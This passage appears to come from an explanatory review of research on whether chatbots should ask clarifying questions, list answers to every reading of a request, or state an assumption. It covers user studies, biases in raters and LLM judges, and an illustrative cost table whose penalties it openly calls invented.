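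Part of the result may have a more favourable explanation. Replies without questions followed random preferences rather than the person's own, so participants had more reason to ask for changes. Requests based on preference fell from 19% of replies without questions to 11% with them. When Zheng and colleagues looked only at the faulty paragraphs, participants accepted 57% without questions and 66% with them, a difference that could be due to chance. The study can't separate the effect of being asked from the effect of getting a more personal reply. The participants also had nothing at stake beyond a small bonus, and might check more carefully before renting a real apartment.

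Raters who label a clarifying question in isolation can underrate it because they don't see its benefit, but a satisfaction rating at the end of the conversation can overrate it. Suppose a developer counts a conversation as good if the user accepts the reply unchanged. At the rates in this study, a chatbot that asked questions and then always made an error would pass 52% of the time. A chatbot that answered immediately would have to be right 59% of the time to match it. This comparison exaggerates the danger for serious errors, because each faulty reply in the study got only one requirement wrong.

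Labels based on comparing the final answer with a known correct one avoid this problem. If there is no such answer, the developer can wait to collect the label until the user has learned the result, as Liang and colleagues did with their shoppers. That may be impossible for the medals question, because a user given the wrong gold count might never find out. In a pilot with 21 people, Zheng and colleagues found that six noticed a broken requirement but only one noticed a factual error.

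### Listing the readings or stating an assumption

A model can spare the user a clarifying question by answering every reading of the request, or by answering one and saying which it chose. For each of 100 ambiguous questions in *Asking Clarification Questions to Handle Ambiguity in Open-Domain QA*, three people chose between getting a list of answers to all readings and answering a clarifying question first. The majority preferred the clarifying question in 59 cases and the list in 33, with no majority in the other 8. All three preferred the list in only five cases, none of which had more than three readings.

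These people described what they would prefer, but they didn't have to go through the extra turn. In the study by Zhang, Wang and colleagues, the LLM judge showed the opposite preference, scoring answers that covered several readings well above clarifying questions. The requests differed, but a developer who relies on such a judge could end up with a model that gives longer lists of readings than users want.

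Berant and colleagues compared clarifying questions with lists of answers by accuracy, using a simulated user who picked the relevant part out of each list. On ambiguous questions, lists were more accurate than a single direct answer by 1.3 points on AmbigQA and 2.4 on PACIFIC, a smaller gain than clarifying questions gave. The gain may have been smaller because the untrained Gemma model wrote poor lists.

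No published study appears to have asked users to compare either reply with a committed answer that states its assumption. Zheng and colleagues suggest marking which parts of a reply depend on assumptions, but they didn't test this. The value of such a reply, like that of any committed answer, depends on how many users notice when their request has been misread. Participants who got immediate replies later said they had noticed the specific error in half of the faulty ones. If half of misread users notice, and a correction is as burdensome and as likely to succeed as a clarifying question, stating an assumption is better than asking when more than about 74% of users intend the most common reading.

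The table compares the three replies under that assumption. An extra turn carries a penalty of 0.1 unless the row lists another value, and each extra reading in a list carries a penalty of 0.02 on a screen or 0.2 when spoken. These penalties are invented, and the model can answer correctly under every reading.

| Request | Stated assumption | List | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two readings, 60/40, on a screen | 0.77 | **0.98** | 0.85 |
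| Two readings, 60/40, spoken | 0.77 | 0.80 | **0.85** |
| Two readings, 95/5, spoken | **0.97** | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| Two readings, 60/40, spoken, extra turn costs 0.4 | 0.71 | **0.80** | 0.55 |
| Twenty equally common readings, on a screen | 0.45 | 0.62 | **0.85** |

When the user is reading on a screen, the best answer to the medals question is "121 medals, 46 of them gold". A clarifying question is more useful when the request has many readings or each answer is long. A user planning a trip would rather be asked which month they meant than get three complete travel plans. With twenty readings, one question may not be enough, but asking two would still be the better option, at 0.75.

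Stating an assumption works well for requests with one dominant reading, and such requests may be common outside benchmarks. *Clarifying the Path to User Satisfaction* (2024) compared clarifying questions in two collections of web searches. In one collection, the questions were clearly less useful for searches with several distinct meanings than for broad searches with several aspects. The paper's suggested explanation is that most people who enter an ambiguous search want its most popular meaning.

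The table also leaves out any harm from a misreading beyond lost time and not getting the right answer. If the model is about to delete files or send money, a correction may come too late, so a clarifying question can be worth asking even when the likely reading is fairly clear.
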